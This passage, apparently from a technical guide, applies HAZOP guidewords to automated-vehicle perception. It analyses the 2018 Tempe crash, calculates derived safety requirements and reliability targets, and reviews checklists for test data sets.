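Molloy and McDermid added INTERMITTENT. It covers objects that the system identifies, loses and identifies again, and objects whose classification keeps changing. They accept that it could be a special case of NO, but want the team to consider it explicitly. They observe that cameras now rarely fail completely, while manufacturers have less control over intermittent faults and processing errors.

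Accuracy in single images does not reveal this deviation. Suppose a detector classifies a parked car correctly in five of ten images and as "other" in the rest. If the correct images all come first, the class changes once. If the two classes alternate, it changes nine times. Accuracy is 50% in both cases, but software that relies on a stable class would have far more trouble with the alternating sequence. Testers therefore need video, in which they can count the changes for each object and measure the longest gap.

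### The 2018 crash in Tempe

Molloy and McDermid use a fatal crash as an example of both LATE and INTERMITTENT. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had developed the driving system and installed it in a Volvo. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

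The system classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal typical of its class. For example, it expected a vehicle in a traffic lane to continue along that lane. Objects classified as "other" had no goal, and the system treated them as static. Whenever an object's class changed, the system stopped using the object's earlier positions. The following timeline comes from data the car recorded.

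| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Static; partly in the car's path |
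| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; fully in its path |

The class changed at least five times, and several more times between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds before impact. After almost every change, the system had no earlier positions to use and predicted that she would stay still. When a class lasted long enough, the system predicted that she would travel along the left lane like a vehicle or a cyclist. She was walking across the road towards the car's path.

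According to the NTSB, the system classified Herzberg as a bicycle 1.2 seconds before impact and never classified her as a pedestrian. Molloy and McDermid wrongly write that it identified her as a pedestrian only at that moment. They also say that the system at one time predicted movement along the left-turn lanes, but the timeline gives the left through lane, next to the car.

The first error affects the lesson a team would draw. If the system had recognised a pedestrian too late, the obvious remedy would be a faster pedestrian detector, but a change to "pedestrian" at 1.2 seconds would also have discarded her earlier positions. According to the NTSB, the system might predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk, but only from movement it observed while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions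 when its class changed.

The guidewords fit the crash better if the team applies them separately to the object's presence, class and predicted path. Presence did not deviate in the last 5.6 seconds, because the system detected something and tracked it until impact. The deviations were OTHER THAN and INTERMITTENT for class, and LATE for predicted path.

The system's braking limits give a rough idea of how late it placed Herzberg in the car's path. It could brake at no more than 7 metres per second squared, and could increase its braking by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second. Within those limits, a car travelling at 20 metres per second (45 mph) needs about 42 metres to stop, so it would have had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before it would otherwise have reached her. The system first detected Herzberg 3.5 seconds before this deadline, but first placed her fully in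 the car's path 0.9 seconds after it.

The deadline would differ for another car. Volvo simulated its own emergency braking, which was inactive while Uber's system was driving. In the simulation, the Volvo system started braking 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations, because slowing the car gave the pedestrian time to get past. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked ideally.

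Uber's precautions against false positives also lengthened the delay. When the system detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second to check the hazard, because Uber was concerned that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. After that second, the system could no longer avoid the collision within its limits, so it sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h). A team that adds a delay in response to AS WELL AS should therefore recheck the deadline under LATE.

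The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was the human operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her. It listed Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment among the contributing factors. It also found that the system's design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. If a HAZOP team's design intent had the same gap, the team might not have treated failure to detect a pedestrian in the middle of the road as a deviation.

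### BEFORE and AFTER in systems that track objects

Molloy and McDermid dropped BEFORE and AFTER because they are interested in what the world model contains, not in the order in which the system identified it. They mention that the two guidewords could apply to a sensor that sends out its own signal, such as radar, because it may receive reflections in the wrong order if they travel by different routes. They decided that this was not relevant for now.

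The reasoning works for a detector that handles each image separately. If a car and a pedestrian are both in the list, it doesn't matter which the detector found first. But a tracker calculates speed and direction from successive positions, so it needs them in the right order.

Suppose a pedestrian crosses the road at 1.5 metres per second, and the tracker should receive positions of 0, 0.15 and 0.30 metres, a tenth of a second apart. If the last two arrive in the wrong order and the tracker assumes the order is right, it calculates a speed of 3 metres per second forwards and then 1.5 metres per second backwards, as if the pedestrian had run and then turned round.

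A team studying the world model could still find these errors under MORE and REVERSE, which partly supports Molloy and McDermid's choice. But neither guideword would prompt the team to ask whether the data had arrived in order. Someone would have to think of that cause unprompted to reach the remedy, which is to attach the time of measurement to each position and sort by it.

Uber's system, which combined lidar, radar and camera data, depended on the order of detections. The NTSB notes that its tracking gave higher priority to more recent detections. A system with this rule could prioritize old information if it mistook a delayed detection for a new one. Nothing in the Tempe timeline suggests that this happened there, so the case doesn't show that detection order caused the crash.

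Sometimes the world model includes the order of events. At an American junction with stop signs on every approach, the first vehicle to arrive normally goes first. If the system wrongly reports that its own car arrived before another, the car may pull out when it should wait. REVERSE might prompt the team to consider this error for two vehicles, but it is a poor fit for three or four.

The team can therefore safely drop BEFORE and AFTER for a detector that works on single images. The team should keep them when tracking is a separate node, or when traffic rules depend on who acted first.

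### Classifying failures from 2025 and 2026

In September 2025 the electric-car maker Rivian reported a recall of some of its 2025 models to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). NHTSA's recall notice (2025) states that the cars' hands-free highway software might fail to correctly identify a lead vehicle, and that 24,214 cars were potentially affected. TFLcar's *Rivian Recalls More Than 24,000 Vehicles to Address Highway Assist Software Malfunction* reports that the recall followed an accident in stop-and-go traffic in which the software misclassified an object. Rivian's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V585* (2025) states that the company knew of no injuries and had already installed newer software on over 99% of the cars.

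The best guideword for this failure is OTHER THAN, because the system gave an object the wrong class. NHTSA, however, describes the danger as a failure to detect another vehicle, which would be NO. Both can apply, because if the system classifies the car ahead as something else, the world model contains the object but no lead vehicle. A team would enter OTHER THAN for the parameter "class of object" and NO for the parameter "lead vehicle", and note that the first deviation can cause the second.

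A wrong entry in the world model can also come from a human mistake. In a January 2026 incident that the NTSB is investigating, a driverless Waymo car stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas, and prompted a remote worker to say whether the bus had active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. The guideword is NO, applied to the parameter "active signals", and the cause is the worker's mistake. A HAZOP team would miss this cause if its causes column listed only sensor faults and model errors.

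The outcome of a crash may also not be enough to identify the guideword. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two 2024 crashes in which Ford cars using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles at over 70 mph. The cars recorded no braking by the driver or the system before impact. Perception may have missed the stationary vehicles (NO) or detected them too late to act (LATE). It may also have reported them correctly to software that then failed to brake, which would not be a perception deviation. An analyst would need a record of what the perception component reported in the last few seconds to tell which happened. Uber's test car kept such a record, but the NTSB found that US rules do not require manufacturers to record data on partial automation.

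## From a deviation to a safety requirement

A derived safety requirement is one the team writes because a deviation could contribute to a hazard. Like the design intent, it needs a tolerance, which the team can often calculate from the car's motion. The values in the calculations below are illustrative unless attributed to a source.

### The lane-centring and cruise-control worksheets

Molloy and McDermid's lane-centring worksheet covers a camera system and six parameters: the drivable area, the lane markings, the car's position in the lane, its orientation, the current lane curvature and the curvature ahead. Their cruise-control worksheet covers a radar system and four parameters: the distance and relative velocity of the vehicle ahead, and the car's own velocity and acceleration. They leave the method's column for derived safety requirements out of the published worksheets, but discuss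 a few requirements in the text. For example, if the radar reports too high a relative velocity, they require correct performance "within some error". They do not calculate that error, and expect UN regulations to supply the detail in many cases.

Two lane-centring rows apply the guideword LESS to curvature. In the row for current curvature, the car steers too little and runs wide. The deviation column describes the reported curvature as "more than actual", as in the MORE row above, but the word should be "less" because the hazard column describes understeering. In the row for the curvature ahead, the car doesn't slow down enough for the bend and reaches the limits of its lateral acceleration and steering rate. It may drift across lanes on a motorway, and on other roads it may meet oncoming traffic or leave the road. The second row is easier to quantify because its hazard depends mainly on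 speed.

### Calculating the curvature requirement

Curvature is one divided by the radius of the bend, so LESS means the bend appears gentler than it is. A car's lateral (sideways) acceleration in a bend is its speed squared divided by the radius.

Suppose the planner, the software that chooses the speed, aims for a lateral acceleration of 2 m/s², and the limit is 3 m/s². On a bend with a radius of 250 metres, the right speed is 22.4 m/s (80 km/h). If the camera system reports a radius of 500 metres, the planner chooses 31.6 m/s (114 km/h). At that speed, the real bend requires 4 m/s², which is over the limit.

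If the steering software enforces the limit, the car can't follow the bend. Its sideways acceleration is 1 m/s² less than the bend requires, which moves it 0.85 metres off its line in 1.3 seconds. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres on each side, so it starts to cross the lane marking after travelling about 41 metres.

The planner chooses the speed that would give a lateral acceleration of 2 m/s² at the reported curvature. The real lateral acceleration is therefore 2 m/s² times the ratio of true to reported curvature. To keep it at or below 3 m/s², the reported curvature must be at least two thirds of the true value. In the example, the camera system could report a radius of up to 375 metres. At that radius, the planner would choose 27.4 m/s, and the real lateral acceleration would be 3 m/s².

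A complete requirement must specify which bends it covers as well as a ratio. On an almost straight road, the camera system could easily report half the true curvature without affecting safety. If the car never exceeds 120 km/h, its lateral acceleration stays within 3 m/s² on any bend with a radius above about 370 metres, whatever the camera system reports. The requirement therefore only needs to cover tighter bends.

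The report must also come early enough for the car to brake before the bend. Slowing from 120 km/h to 22.4 m/s at 2 m/s² takes 153 metres, so a curvature report that becomes correct only at the start of the bend is too late. Brief errors during the approach matter less. If a wrong report delays braking by 1.9 seconds, the car still enters the bend at 27.4 m/s, just within the limit.

The guideword MORE gives the upper bound on the reported curvature. If the bend appears tighter than it is, the car slows too much. Molloy and McDermid list the consequences as traffic building up behind and frustrated drivers overtaking. If the team decides the car should never choose less than 80% of the right speed, the reported curvature can be at most 1.56 times the true value (1/0.8²).

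| Field | Entry (illustrative values) |
|---|---|
| Parameter and guideword | Curvature ahead, LESS |
| Deviation | The reported curvature is below two thirds of the true curvature |
| Hazard | The car enters the bend too fast to stay in its lane |
| Causes | Camera fault; wrong interpretation of the image; conflict with the map |
| Derived safety requirement | On bends with a radius of 250 to 370 metres, the reported curvature shall be between 0.67 and 1.56 times the true curvature from 155 metres before the bend |
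| Test | Compare the reports with a survey of the road |

The lower bound of 0.67 uses up the whole margin between the planner's aim and the limit. If the car also drives 5% faster than planned, its lateral acceleration rises by about 10%, and the reported curvature must be at least 74% of the true value. The team should divide the margin explicitly, or the developers of the camera system and of the speed control may each assume they can use all of it.

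The team can also change another part of the system. If the planner aims for 1.5 m/s² instead of 2, the reported curvature only needs to be at least half the true value. The car then takes bends 13% more slowly. This may be better than collecting more images of bends, especially if nobody knows whether more would be enough.

The same calculation works for cruise control. If the car is set to stay two seconds behind the vehicle ahead and the minimum gap is 1.5 seconds, the radar must report no more than 1.33 times the true distance. At that limit, a car travelling at 30 m/s would be 45 metres behind when the radar reported 60.

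### Finding the legal limit

The requirement depends heavily on the limit for lateral acceleration. Molloy and McDermid first give this limit as 3 m/s² in normal operation and 5 m/s² in an emergency, but later as 3 m/s², or 4 m/s² if the manufacturer permits it. They cite UN Regulation No. 79, on steering equipment, both times. If the planner aims for 2 m/s², limits of 3, 4 and 5 m/s² would require the reported curvature to be at least 67%, 50% and 40% of the true value, respectively. A team should therefore take the limit from the version of the regulation that applies to its vehicle, and record that version in the worksheet.

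The limit could also vary with speed and weather. *UN R79*, a page from the vehicle-regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs, describes a 2020 proposal to allow up to 4 m/s² at speeds up to 60 km/h, falling steadily to 3 m/s² at 80 km/h. The proposal would have applied only without heavy rain and at temperatures above 4°C. The UN working group was divided, and the page records that the Netherlands opposed a revised version in February 2021. Under a rule like this, the limit at 70 km/h would be 3.5 m/s², and the minimum ratio would be 57%.

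The team should also check how the regulation measures acceleration. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Consolidated Revisions and Amendments*, a 2021 amendment requires testers to take at least 100 samples per second in dynamic tests and to record where on the vehicle they measured acceleration.

A legal limit doesn't guarantee that the tyres can grip. On ice they may not provide even 3 m/s², so the team needs a lower limit for ice or a requirement that the system does not operate on it.

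### Calculating the time available for detection

LATE leads to a requirement on distance and time. A car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and braking at 6 m/s² needs 33.3 metres to stop. If the detector first reports a stationary pedestrian at 60 metres, the car has 26.7 metres, or 1.33 seconds, before it must start braking. In that time the tracker has to confirm the pedestrian, the planner has to command a stop, and the brakes have to build up pressure.

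The time shrinks quickly if the car is faster or the road is slippery.

| Speed | Braking | Stopping distance | Time left after detection at 60 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s | 6 m/s² | 33.3 m | 1.33 s |
| 20 m/s | 4 m/s² | 50.0 m | 0.50 s |
| 25 m/s | 6 m/s² | 52.1 m | 0.32 s |

A requirement to detect pedestrians at 60 metres therefore needs to state the car's maximum speed and the braking it assumes. At 25 m/s, the detector would have to report the pedestrian at 85 metres to leave the same 1.33 seconds.

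Calculating an example can also expose mistakes in a worksheet. In Molloy and McDermid's emergency-braking worksheet, one row lists an overestimated distance as a cause of late braking, but another says that the same error makes the car brake too early. If the car starts braking at a reported distance of 33.3 metres from a stationary object, and the radar reports distances 20% too long, the real distance is 27.8 metres. The car then hits the object at 8.2 m/s (29 km/h), so the row for late braking is right.

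### How missed frames become a late detection

A detector may miss a pedestrian in one frame and find them in the next. Each miss is a NO deviation, but a single miss usually doesn't affect the car. Many trackers wait for several detections before they confirm an object, so that one false detection doesn't make the car brake. With such a tracker, single-frame misses can together delay confirmation of the pedestrian, which is a LATE deviation.

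Suppose the camera takes 10 frames per second and the tracker needs three detections in a row to confirm a pedestrian. The 1.33 seconds contain 13 frames. If the planner and the brakes need half a second, only 8 frames remain for the tracker. The table gives the probability that the tracker has still not confirmed the pedestrian, assuming the frames are independent.

| Probability of detection in each frame | Unconfirmed after 13 frames | Unconfirmed after 8 frames |
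|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38% | 58% |
| 0.8 | 1.5% | 9.1% |
| 0.9 | 0.08% | 1.8% |

To calculate these figures, let q(n) be the probability that n frames contain no run of three detections, and p the probability of detection in each frame. Any sequence without such a run must start with a miss, with one detection and a miss, or with two detections and a miss. After the miss, the count starts again. This gives

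q(n) = (1 − p) q(n − 1) + p(1 − p) q(n − 2) + p²(1 − p) q(n − 3),

with q(0), q(1) and q(2) equal to 1.

Assuming independence usually makes the figures too optimistic. Consecutive frames show the same person in the same clothes and light, so whatever caused the first miss is likely to cause the next. *Planning for Mistakes*, a textbook chapter on designing systems that contain learned models, gives the example of an obstacle detector for trains that is 99.99% accurate on average but consistently fails to detect wheelchair users, so more frames would not help it find them.

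In the extreme case, a detector with an average of 0.8 always finds four pedestrians out of five and never finds the fifth. The tracker then fails to confirm 20% of pedestrians instead of 1.5%. With an average of 0.5, it fails to confirm 50% instead of 38%.

Dependence between frames can also help if it is brief. Suppose the average detection probability is 0.5 and each frame has a 70% chance of giving the same result as the previous one. Detections then tend to come in runs, and the proportion unconfirmed after 13 frames falls from 38% to about 22%. These figures are too optimistic when the cause of the misses, such as dark clothing, lasts for most of the car's approach.

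A better requirement applies to each approach to a pedestrian as a whole: the tracker shall confirm at least 99.9% of pedestrians no more than 8 frames after they come within 60 metres. Testers can count failures in recordings without assuming anything about how frames depend on each other. Even if they find no failures, they need about 3,000 independent approaches, with many different pedestrians, to support the 99.9% figure with 95% confidence. The team should also set a separate figure for each difficult group, such as wheelchair users.

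Gauerhof and colleagues' stricter rule for the pedestrian crossing uses a fixed limit instead of a probability, so the detector may miss no more than one frame in any five in a row. A tracker that needs three detections in a row will then always confirm the pedestrian by the sixth frame. In the worst case, the detector misses the third frame and must then detect the pedestrian in the next three. Six frames take 0.6 seconds at 10 frames per second, which fits within the time available. The rule is only useful if the detector meets it for every pedestrian, and a test can't show that for pedestrians it didn't include.

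### Rejecting impossible values

Molloy and McDermid apply REVERSE to the distance to the vehicle ahead and derive a requirement to detect and reject negative values. They mention a medical device that caused two deaths, partly because it failed to respond to impossible values, so the requirement is worth writing down even if it seems obvious.

For a radar with a range of 200 metres, the requirement could be to reject any distance that is negative or above 200 metres. *Planning for Mistakes* calls such a hard-coded range a guardrail. It catches values outside the range, whatever caused the error, but misses wrong values within it. The curvature error above would pass, because a bend with a radius of 500 metres is plausible.

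The software can catch a reversed velocity by comparing the reported velocity with the change in distance. If the distance falls from 40 to 37.5 metres in half a second, the gap is closing at 5 m/s. If the radar reports that it is opening at 5 m/s, the two values differ by 10 m/s. The values can also differ when the radar is correct. If each distance may be wrong by 0.2 metres, the calculated speed may be wrong by 0.8 m/s. If the vehicle ahead brakes at 6 m/s², its speed at the end of the half second is 1.5 m/s below its average over that time. Together these differences come to 2.3 m/s, so the team could reject a reported velocity that differs from the calculated one by more than 2.5 m/s. This would catch the reversal at 5 m/s but not one at 1 m/s, where the difference is only 2 m/s.

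The requirement must also specify what happens after the software rejects a value, because the rejection turns a REVERSE deviation into a NO deviation. If the software replaced the distance with zero, the car might brake hard for no reason. It could instead predict the distance from the last accepted values, but only briefly. If the vehicle ahead starts braking at 6 m/s² just after the last good value, the prediction is wrong by 0.75 metres after half a second and by 3 metres after one second. At 10 frames per second, the software could use predictions for five frames and stay within a tolerance of 1 metre. After that it should treat the sensor as failed, and use another sensor or slow the car down.

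### From the worksheet to a fault tree

So far each calculation has covered one deviation. A hazard often has several causes, and some of them lead to harm only in combination. A fault tree shows these combinations. The harmful outcome, called the top event, is at the top. Its causes are below it, joined by OR gates where any one of them is enough and by AND gates where all of them are necessary. Causes that the analyst doesn't break down further are called basic events.

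Molloy and McDermid's emergency-braking row for LATE already has the form of a small fault tree. The top event is late braking, and an OR gate joins its four causes: errors in the relative velocity, the distance, the car's own velocity and its acceleration. Each cause has its own row in the worksheet, where the team can find what leads to it.

*Planning for Mistakes* recommends treating the failure of a learned model as a basic event, because analysts can rarely say exactly why a model failed. In its example, a driverless train traps a passenger in a door if the camera system misses the passenger and the door's pressure sensor also fails. The designers may be unable to prevent the model's mistakes, but they can add a second pressure sensor so that the door traps a passenger only if both sensors fail as well.

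If the team has a tolerable probability for the top event, it can work down the tree to find a target for the model. Suppose an underwater vehicle may come too close to a structure on no more than 1 mission in 10,000. Navigation faults cause this on 4 missions in 100,000, which leaves 6 in 100,000 for the object classifier. A classifier error is only dangerous if the vehicle's sonar also misses the structure, which happens 1 time in 100. The classifier may therefore make such an error on up to 6 missions in 1,000.

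The AND gate makes the target 100 times easier to meet, but only if the two failures are independent. If the sonar misses the structure on 1 in 10 of the missions where the classifier fails, perhaps because both have trouble with thin cables, the vehicle comes too close on 6.4 missions in 10,000, more than six times the tolerable rate. The team should look for shared causes in the HAZOP worksheets before multiplying the two probabilities.

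### A reliability target for an underwater vehicle's classifier

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, carried HAZOP results through all these steps for a simulated underwater vehicle. The vehicle follows a route, inspects structures such as pipes and docks by itself. It uses YOLO to recognise six kinds of object. Dong and colleagues started from properties the mission should have, including no collisions, a safe distance from structures and safe docking. They then used Qi and colleagues' method to look for deviations.

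One worksheet row concerns the data passed from object detection to obstacle avoidance and path planning. The guideword is "wrong value" and the cause is misclassification. The consequences include erratic navigation, collision and a failed inspection. One mitigation is a minimum reliability for the classifier on critical objects, so the row already contains a requirement, but without a numerical value.

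A HAZOP row can't go straight into a fault tree, because one deviation may have several causes and several consequences. Dong and colleagues therefore first write out a chain of events from one cause to one consequence. In their example, the chain leads from the misclassification of a structure, through three intermediate events, to the loss of a safe distance. The cause becomes a basic event, the consequence becomes the top event, and the chain becomes one path through the tree. The analysts add gates where several chains meet. They then try different probabilities for the basic events until the top event's probability is tolerable and the targets for the basic events are practical. If the classifier misses its target, the developers retrain it and assess it again.

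Dong and colleagues express the classifier's target as the probability that it misclassifies an input drawn at random from those the vehicle will meet in use. They divide the inputs into small cells, estimate the error rate in each cell by testing slightly altered inputs, and weight each rate by how often inputs from that cell occur. In a simple test on points in a square, weighting raised the average error rate from 0.30% to 0.49%, because the errors lay in an area where points were common.

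*Planning for Mistakes* warns against this kind of reasoning because a model's mistakes are not random and the same input usually produces the same mistake. This objection is only partly right. Even if the model always gives the same answer to the same image, chance affects which images the vehicle encounters, so the probability has a clear meaning. But the estimate is wrong if the test data don't represent the vehicle's real use, and Dong and colleagues accept that they may not. Developers often collect equal numbers of examples of each kind of object, regardless of how common each kind is in the sea.

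Their definition also assumes that successive inputs are independent, which video frames are not. The team can avoid this assumption when it converts a target per mission into a target per image. If a mission involves 1,000 images, the probability of at least one misclassification is at most 1,000 times the probability for a single image, whether or not the images are independent. The target of 6 missions in 1,000 from the example above then becomes 6 images in a million. Demonstrating this would take about 500,000 independent test images without an error. The target is this strict partly because every misclassified image counts as dangerous, even if the vehicle would ignore an error that lasts one frame.

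A single target for all objects can also mask poor detection of an important one. Dong and colleagues compared normal training with adversarial training, which uses images altered to cause mistakes. Adversarial training reduced the underwater classifier's estimated probability of misclassification. But its average precision (a standard measure of detection quality, with a maximum of 1) for the docking cage fell from 0.91 to 0.71 on the test images. Docking is one of the mission's safety properties, so the team should give the docking cage its own target.

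The target doesn't cover timing either. Dong and colleagues list "too late" as a guideword for the same data flow, but they develop a reliability measure only for classification. They leave detection timing, object location and tracking to future work. A classifier could therefore meet its target while the vehicle still reacts too late.

Dong and colleagues also set no numerical target for the vehicle. They propose that it be at least as safe as the human divers or remote operators who do the work now, but they lack data on how often those people have accidents, and they urge manufacturers and operators to collect it. Without that data, the team has to justify the tolerable rate for the top event in some other way, and an error in that rate carries through to every target derived from it.

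## Applying guidewords to scenes, data sets and labels

Developers show that a perception component meets its requirements by testing it on recorded images. A good result means little if the images leave out situations in which the component fails. To look for such gaps, a team can apply guidewords to the scene in front of the camera and list the situations that the images should contain. It can also apply guidewords to the data set itself, to find mistakes in how people collected and labelled the images.

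### How Zendel and colleagues built their checklist

CV-HAZOP applies guidewords to the scene. Zendel and colleagues chose HAZOP over fault trees and over failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), in which analysts list the ways each part can fail and work out the effects. They thought HAZOP suited systems that analysts know little about at the start, and that its guidewords would inspire ideas in a way the other methods would not.

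They gave each of their seven locations a set of parameters, 52 in all. The medium, for example, has five: transparency, colour, texture, wave properties such as polarisation, and the particles in it. They then chose 17 guidewords, counting a pair such as EARLY/LATE as one. Seven are the standard words from NO to OTHER THAN, and the other ten concern space and time. The table gives five of these ten.

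| Guideword | Example |
|---|---|
| WHERE ELSE | Light reaches the sensor from an unexpected direction |
| SPATIAL PERIODIC | A light source projects a repeating pattern |
| IN FRONT OF / BEHIND | One object completely hides another |
| FASTER / SLOWER | An object moves faster than expected |
| TEMPORAL PERIODIC | A light flickers 50 times per second |

The 52 parameters and 17 guidewords make 884 combinations. At least three of the researchers worked through each location. For every combination, they looked for a meaning, then its consequences, then any resulting hazard. They compared their results and kept a combination if any of them had found a meaning for it. One combination can have several meanings, so the final list had 947 entries. The work took a year. These are three of the entries, slightly reworded.

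| Location and parameter | Guideword | Meaning | Consequence | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single object, texture | NO | The object has no texture | It looks uniform | The algorithm cannot match its pixels reliably |
| Groups of objects, reflectance | CLOSE | A reflecting object is closer to the camera than expected | The reflections are larger than expected | The algorithm takes the mirrored scene for a real one |
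| Camera electronics, exposure | LESS | The exposure is shorter than expected | The sensor captures less light | The algorithm cannot match details in the dark image |

For a pedestrian detector, the mirror entry could mean a shop window that reflects someone across the street.

Some combinations made no sense, such as CLOSE or REMOTE applied to the camera's electronics. Zendel and colleagues still tried every combination, because some unlikely ones led to interpretations they would otherwise have struggled to find. Crawley's advice against reading out every pairing applies to meetings. Researchers who work through the grid separately and meet afterwards avoid much of the tedium, but they need far more time.

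### How much of the checklist existing data sets covered

Zendel and colleagues tried the checklist on stereo vision, which calculates distances from pairs of images. Six experts rejected 552 of the 947 entries as not applicable and could not judge another 106 from the images alone, which left 289. They then looked for at least one example of each remaining entry in three public data sets that researchers were using to compare algorithms. The two Middlebury sets show indoor scenes, and KITTI shows streets filmed from a car.

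| Data set | Image pairs | Hazards found | Share of the 289 | Error rate in hazardous areas, relative to the whole image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middlebury 2006 | 26 | 34 | 12% | 1.15 to 1.95 times |
| Middlebury 2014 | 23 | 57 | 20% | 1.47 to 1.97 times |
| KITTI | 194 | 76 | 26% | 1.05 to 2.23 times |

KITTI contained the most hazards, partly because it was filmed on uncontrolled streets and partly because flaws in its recordings, such as motion blur and windscreen reflections, also count as hazards. It has more than eight times as many image pairs as Middlebury 2014 but only a third more hazards, because filming more of the same kind of street adds few new ones.

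Most of the hazards the experts found involved too much light, too little light, plain surfaces or objects hiding one another. All three data sets lacked many effects of the medium, the sensor and several light sources acting together. An algorithm could therefore do well on all three without its developers learning much about how it copes with fog.

The percentages weight every hazard equally, although drivers meet fog far more often than most of the unusual ones. A hazard also counts as covered if it appears in a single image, but one image is too few to measure an error rate.

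### Whether the hazardous areas were harder

The last column of the table comes from a test of six stereo-matching algorithms. The experts outlined the hazardous area in each image. Zendel and colleagues compared the share of wrong pixels inside the outlines with the share in the whole image. They counted a pixel as wrong if the algorithm's match was more than two pixels off.

All 18 combinations of algorithm and data set had a higher pixel error rate in the hazardous areas than in the images overall, on average 1.6 times as high. To check that this did not come from measuring small patches, the researchers also placed boxes of similar size at random in the same images and found error rates close to those for whole images. They later found that the difference was statistically significant overall, but not for one of the six algorithms.

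KITTI's results varied the most. Its true distances come from a laser scanner, which supplied values for 46% of all pixels but only 37% of those in hazardous areas. Reflections, transparent objects and very dark surfaces disturb the laser as well as the camera, so the test could not count errors in some of the places where they were most likely. This problem is general to testing difficult scenes, and it also affects labels, since a pedestrian who is hard for the detector to pick out is also hard for a labeller to see.

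The experiment had no comparison group of experts who marked difficult areas without the checklist. An experienced engineer would probably have marked glare and blank walls anyway. The results support the claim that the listed hazards make images harder, but they don't show that anyone needed guidewords to find them.

The six algorithms were conventional programs that have since been replaced by better methods, so their error rates are of historical interest. The checklist entries are less dated because glare, fog and dirty lenses have not changed. However, a general checklist cannot identify the gaps in a particular detector's training data.

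### The 2017 study and later work

The generic entries were ambiguous, and two analysts could read the same one quite differently, so Zendel, Honauer and colleagues (2017) rewrote them for stereo vision in *Analyzing Computer Vision Data*. For example, the entry for an object with both shiny and dull surfaces became a large glare spot that hides the same area in both images. They began with about 750 entries, discarded those outside the scope of stereo vision, and merged and rewrote the remaining 350 into 117.

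A hazard counted only if it filled enough of the image to matter, for instance 1/64 of it, and the data set included true distances for that area. At least two people examined each of five groups of data sets: Middlebury, KITTI, the HCI road scenes, and the computer-generated Sintel and Freiburg sets.

Each group contained only 14 to 16 of the 117 hazards. Together they contained 48 different hazards, and 50 appeared in none. The other 19 are presumably those the researchers set aside because true distances were missing, the area was too small or the experts disagreed. Size again made little difference. Sintel has 1,064 images with true distances and Freiburg has 35,454, but each contained 16 hazards. However, the analysts skipped Freiburg's most chaotic scenes.

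The abstract mentions nine algorithms, but the text names eight, one of which used a trained neural network. For every algorithm, the images with hazards tended to be among those with the most errors. In Sintel, 13 hazardous images distinguished the algorithms about as well as 13 randomly chosen ones. The hazardous images also gave the researchers an idea of why an algorithm had failed.

The study lists 32 of the missing situations as suggestions for new data sets. Half are border cases, in which an algorithm should still give a meaningful result, such as two cameras with different patterns of dirt. The others are negative cases, in which the researchers expect the algorithm to fail but want it to do so in a defined way, for example by marking the affected area as invalid. Negative cases include a cracked lens, one camera out of focus, and a cloud of leaves or pollen that hides the whole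 scene. For a car, each negative case suggests a derived safety requirement, such as detecting the cracked lens and no longer relying on that camera.

Zendel (2023) reports in *Test data for dependable computer vision applications* that the checklist had grown to more than 1,000 entries. Zendel and others had used it to plan WildDash, a data set for testing algorithms that divide road scenes into objects and surfaces. For the larger WildDash 2, a classifier preselected frames with likely hazards. This saves a lot of viewing, but a classifier can only pick out the kinds of hazard it has learned to recognise, so people still need to look for the others.

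### The data set as a node

A team can use a checklist of scenes to decide what to photograph. To find faults in an existing data set, the team can treat the data set as a node and apply the classic guidewords to it. The examples below were made up for the pedestrian detector and do not come from a published study. Qi and colleagues redefine MORE, LESS and PART OF for machine learning, and their meanings differ from the ones used here.

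The team should treat the training data, the test data and the labels as separate nodes, because the same deviation has different consequences in each. If the training data contain no wheelchair users, the detector may miss them, but a test that includes them will reveal this. If only the test data lack them, the detector may work for wheelchair users, but the test can't confirm it. If both data sets lack them, the detector may miss wheelchair users and still pass the test.

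The data also need a written intent. The intent for the test data could be to show pedestrians on and near UK crossings, in daylight and varying weather, including at least 299 different wheelchair users, with one correct box for each pedestrian and nobody who also appears in the training data.

| Guideword | Deviation | How to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| NO | A class is missing, such as people on mobility scooters | Compare the classes with a list of road users |
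| MORE | The data contain many near-identical images | Count different people instead of images |
| LESS | A group is too rare | Count each group separately |
| AS WELL AS | Something irrelevant always appears with a group | Test the group against new backgrounds |
| PART OF | A combination is missing, such as wheelchair users in rain | Count combinations of conditions |
| OTHER THAN | A label is wrong | Have a second person label a sample |
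| REVERSE | A mirrored image has swapped left and right, but its label has not | Draw the labels on the mirrored images |
| EARLY | Information from the future has leaked into the training data | Check when each input would be available in the car |
| LATE | The data are out of date, or the sensors are out of step | Compare timestamps and recording dates |
| BEFORE, AFTER | The developers processed the data in the wrong order | Review the sequence of steps |

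NO applies to labels as well as images. If the rules for labellers do not mention mobility scooters, labellers may leave the riders unmarked. Training then teaches the detector to treat these riders as background. Unmarked riders in the test data make the problem worse, because detecting one counts as a false positive.
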